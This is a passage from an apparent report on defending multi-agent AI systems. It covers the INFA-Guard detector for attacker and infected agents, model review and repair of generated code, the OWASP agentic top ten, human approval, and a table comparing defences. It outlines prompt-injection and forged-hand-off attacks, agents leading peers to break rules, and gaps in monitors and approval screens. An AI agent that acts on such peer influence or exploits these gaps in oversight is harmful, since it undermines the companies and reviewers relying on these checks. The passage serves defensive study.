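1. A small model turns each agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A neural network looks at the latest message, how it differs from the one before, and what the agent's neighbours wrote. It then estimates the chance that the agent is an attacker and the chance that it is infected.
2. The software checks these estimates against the network of who talks to whom. An agent can only catch an infection from a neighbour, so an infected agent surrounded by clean ones suggests a mistake. Either the agent is clean after all or the network has missed a bad neighbour.
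3. The software replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it considers least suspicious. A language model removes malicious content from the infected agents' messages, and those agents stay in the group.

Zhou and colleagues tested INFA-Guard with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B on five sets of tasks. On average, 43% of agents were misbehaving after three rounds without a defence, and 10% with INFA-Guard. The study's abstract describes this drop of 33 percentage points as a 33% reduction. G-Safeguard, an earlier method, left 16% misbehaving. INFA-Guard did best or tied for best in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was tool attacks on Qwen3, where another method, AgentSafe, left 0.3% of agents misbehaving and INFA-Guard left 3.7%.

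The method also worked in larger groups without retraining. It reduced misbehaviour after three rounds from 20.9% to 9.1% among 20 agents, and from 17.3% to 9.2% among 50. Token use rose by less than 10%.

However, the tests don't closely resemble the work of a company's agents. In three of the five sets of tasks, misbehaviour meant giving a wrong answer to a quiz or maths question. INFA-Guard also needs at least one round of messages before it can act, and an agent may already have sent the bank details by then. Replacing an agent with a copy of another is harmless when both are answering the same question, but in a company the copy might have the wrong tools and no information about the replaced agent's work.

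### Scanning, review and repair of code

The defences above do little about flaws that a coding agent copies from existing code, because these flaws involve no hostile message. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, security prompts reduced copied flaws but didn't eliminate them. Developers therefore also have to check the code, and they can automate some of the checking.

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested a system that checks code immediately after a model writes it. Four Claude models wrote Python programs for 26 tasks, each likely to produce one of nine types of weakness. Two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, examined each program, and a separate session of the same model reviewed it. The writing model then received the review, with background on similar attacks, and rewrote the program, and the scanners checked the result. In a second version of the system, the writing model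 also received the scanners' warnings before rewriting.

| Model | Warnings per program at first | After model review | After review with scanner warnings | Programs with no warnings, first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 1.04 | 0.62 | 31% and 67% |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 35% and 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 47% and 75% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 54% and 70% |

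Overall, the model's review reduced warnings by 42%, or by 57% when the model was also given the scanners' results. The second figure probably exaggerates the gain in security, because the same scanners were later used to grade the model. Surikov also didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked, so a repair could have removed a warning by removing a feature. Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced a new type of warning, so it makes sense to scan again after every repair.

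The study always used the same model as writer and reviewer, so it gives little evidence on whether a different model would review better. A different model might catch some of the copied flaws that Sun and colleagues' agents missed in their own code, but both models may have learned the same flaws from public code. A second model can also help by sorting a scanner's warnings. Surikov describes a system called SAST-Genius in which a language model did this and removed 91% of the false alarms.

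A scan would probably also have missed Moltbook's lack of access rules. To find such flaws, someone has to log in as an ordinary user and try to open another person's records.

Agents already help to repair flaws in public software. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, looked for signs of coding agents in the commits cited by 35,774 GitHub-reviewed security advisories. These commits are usually the fixes. They found signs of agents in 469 advisories, after excluding 29 in which they had mistaken a person named Devin for the agent Devin. In 448 of the 469, the commit credited an AI tool, and in the other 21 it only added instructions or settings for an agent.

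The 469 advisories made up 0.05% of those published in 2024, 1% in 2025 and 4.1% in 2026. From July to September 2026, the monthly share was between 6.4% and 9.9%. About half concerned flaws rated high or critical, a similar proportion to other advisories from the same months. These figures exclude work by agents that left no signature, and a signature doesn't show how much of a fix the agent wrote. Segal and colleagues also didn't check whether the fixes were correct.

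GitHub reviews advisories before it automatically alerts affected projects, so users may not hear about fixes any sooner even if agents write them faster. Agents' involvement didn't speed up the review. For advisories that began in a project's own repository, the median wait was 7.4 days when an agent was involved and 5.3 days for others published in the same week. Waits grew across the platform as the number of advisories increased, and the median for advisories without signs of an agent rose from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September.

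### OWASP's list and official guidance

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, published a top ten for agentic applications in December 2025. The entries are:

1. hijacking of an agent's goals
2. misuse of tools
3. abuse of identities and privileges
4. supply-chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
6. poisoned memory and context
7. insecure communication between agents
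8. cascading failures
9. exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. rogue agents

A company can use the list to check that it has considered each risk. Several entries may apply to the same attack. The attack on adk-python, for example, combined a hijacked agent, a misused tool and an over-trusted account, and relied on a maintainer believing a forged approval.

National guidance was still developing. In the UK, David C's article for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) implies that companies should plan for some prompt injections to succeed. In the US, the standards agency NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, have started an initiative on standards for agents, and CAISI has published a summary of responses it received about agent security. Kasselman and colleagues have drafted a proposal for how agents should prove their identity and obtain permissions.

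None of these documents binds private companies. OWASP's list is voluntary, and the NCSC article is advice. NIST develops standards but doesn't regulate companies, and the identity proposal is only a draft. A customer can still require a supplier to follow such guidance by writing it into a contract.

### Approval by a person

Human approval is Meta's fallback for agents that need all three properties in the Rule of Two. A person may notice something that no policy covers, such as a refund that makes no sense for a particular customer, and can stop an irreversible action before it happens. AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow's assistant worked only when the agents could use their tools without approval.

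People may approve harmful actions by habit. Meta warns of "a user blindly confirming a warning" but gives no figures. Surikov cites a related 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that developers over-trust AI-generated code and skip critical review. But reviewing code takes longer than clicking a button, so we can't infer from this how often people approve a harmful action without reading it.

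The number of requests an employee has to review probably has a large effect on whether they notice a hostile one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee reviews 100 actions a day and one in 10,000 is hostile. The employee will see a hostile request about once every 100 days, after thousands of harmless ones. If software approved the routine actions and left five a day for the employee, they would probably check each one more carefully. But this helps only if the hostile request is among the five, so the company has to select actions by how much harm they could do, which would include payments to new accounts.

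The approval screen also has to show what will happen, unlike the misleading one in Nguyen and colleagues' example. It should take the recipient, amount or command from the call itself, not from the agent's description. Even an accurate screen would not have protected a maintainer who relied on the forged review in adk-python without reading the code.

Meta acknowledges that human approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background, and is studying whether other agents could supervise them. A supervising agent doesn't get tired, but if it reads the same hostile text, that text may fool it too.

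### Which defence helps with which failure

The table compares these defences on four failures: forged hand-offs, peer influence, stolen tokens, and flaws that a coding agent copies from existing code. In a forged hand-off, an outsider's request reaches an agent as if a trusted agent had made it. Peer influence means that agents lead each other to break rules, with or without an attacker. Researchers haven't tested every defence against every failure, so some entries are judgements based on how the defence works.

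| Defence | Forged hand-off | Peer influence | Stolen token | Copied code flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and model training | Stops many known attacks, fewer adaptive ones | Little evidence | No effect | Little evidence |
| CaMeL in each agent | Stops most, but text can cross as an instruction | Helps only if peers' messages count as data | No effect | No effect |
| Rule of Two | Limits the damage if the company counts all connected agents | Limits the damage | Leaves less to steal | No effect |
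| Narrow, short-lived tokens and separate accounts | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit how long and where a thief can use it | No effect |
| Messages that carry their origin | Strong if software enforces the split | Show who started a request, but not whether it is right | No effect | No effect |
| INFA-Guard | May detect it after the first round | Reduced it in laboratory tests with attackers | No effect | No effect |
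| Scanning, model review and repair | No effect | No effect | Can find passwords and keys left in code | Catch some, but often miss faulty access rules |
| Human approval | Helps if the screen shows the real action | Helps if the person is independent of the agents | Little effect, since the thief can act without the agent | Depends on someone reading the code |
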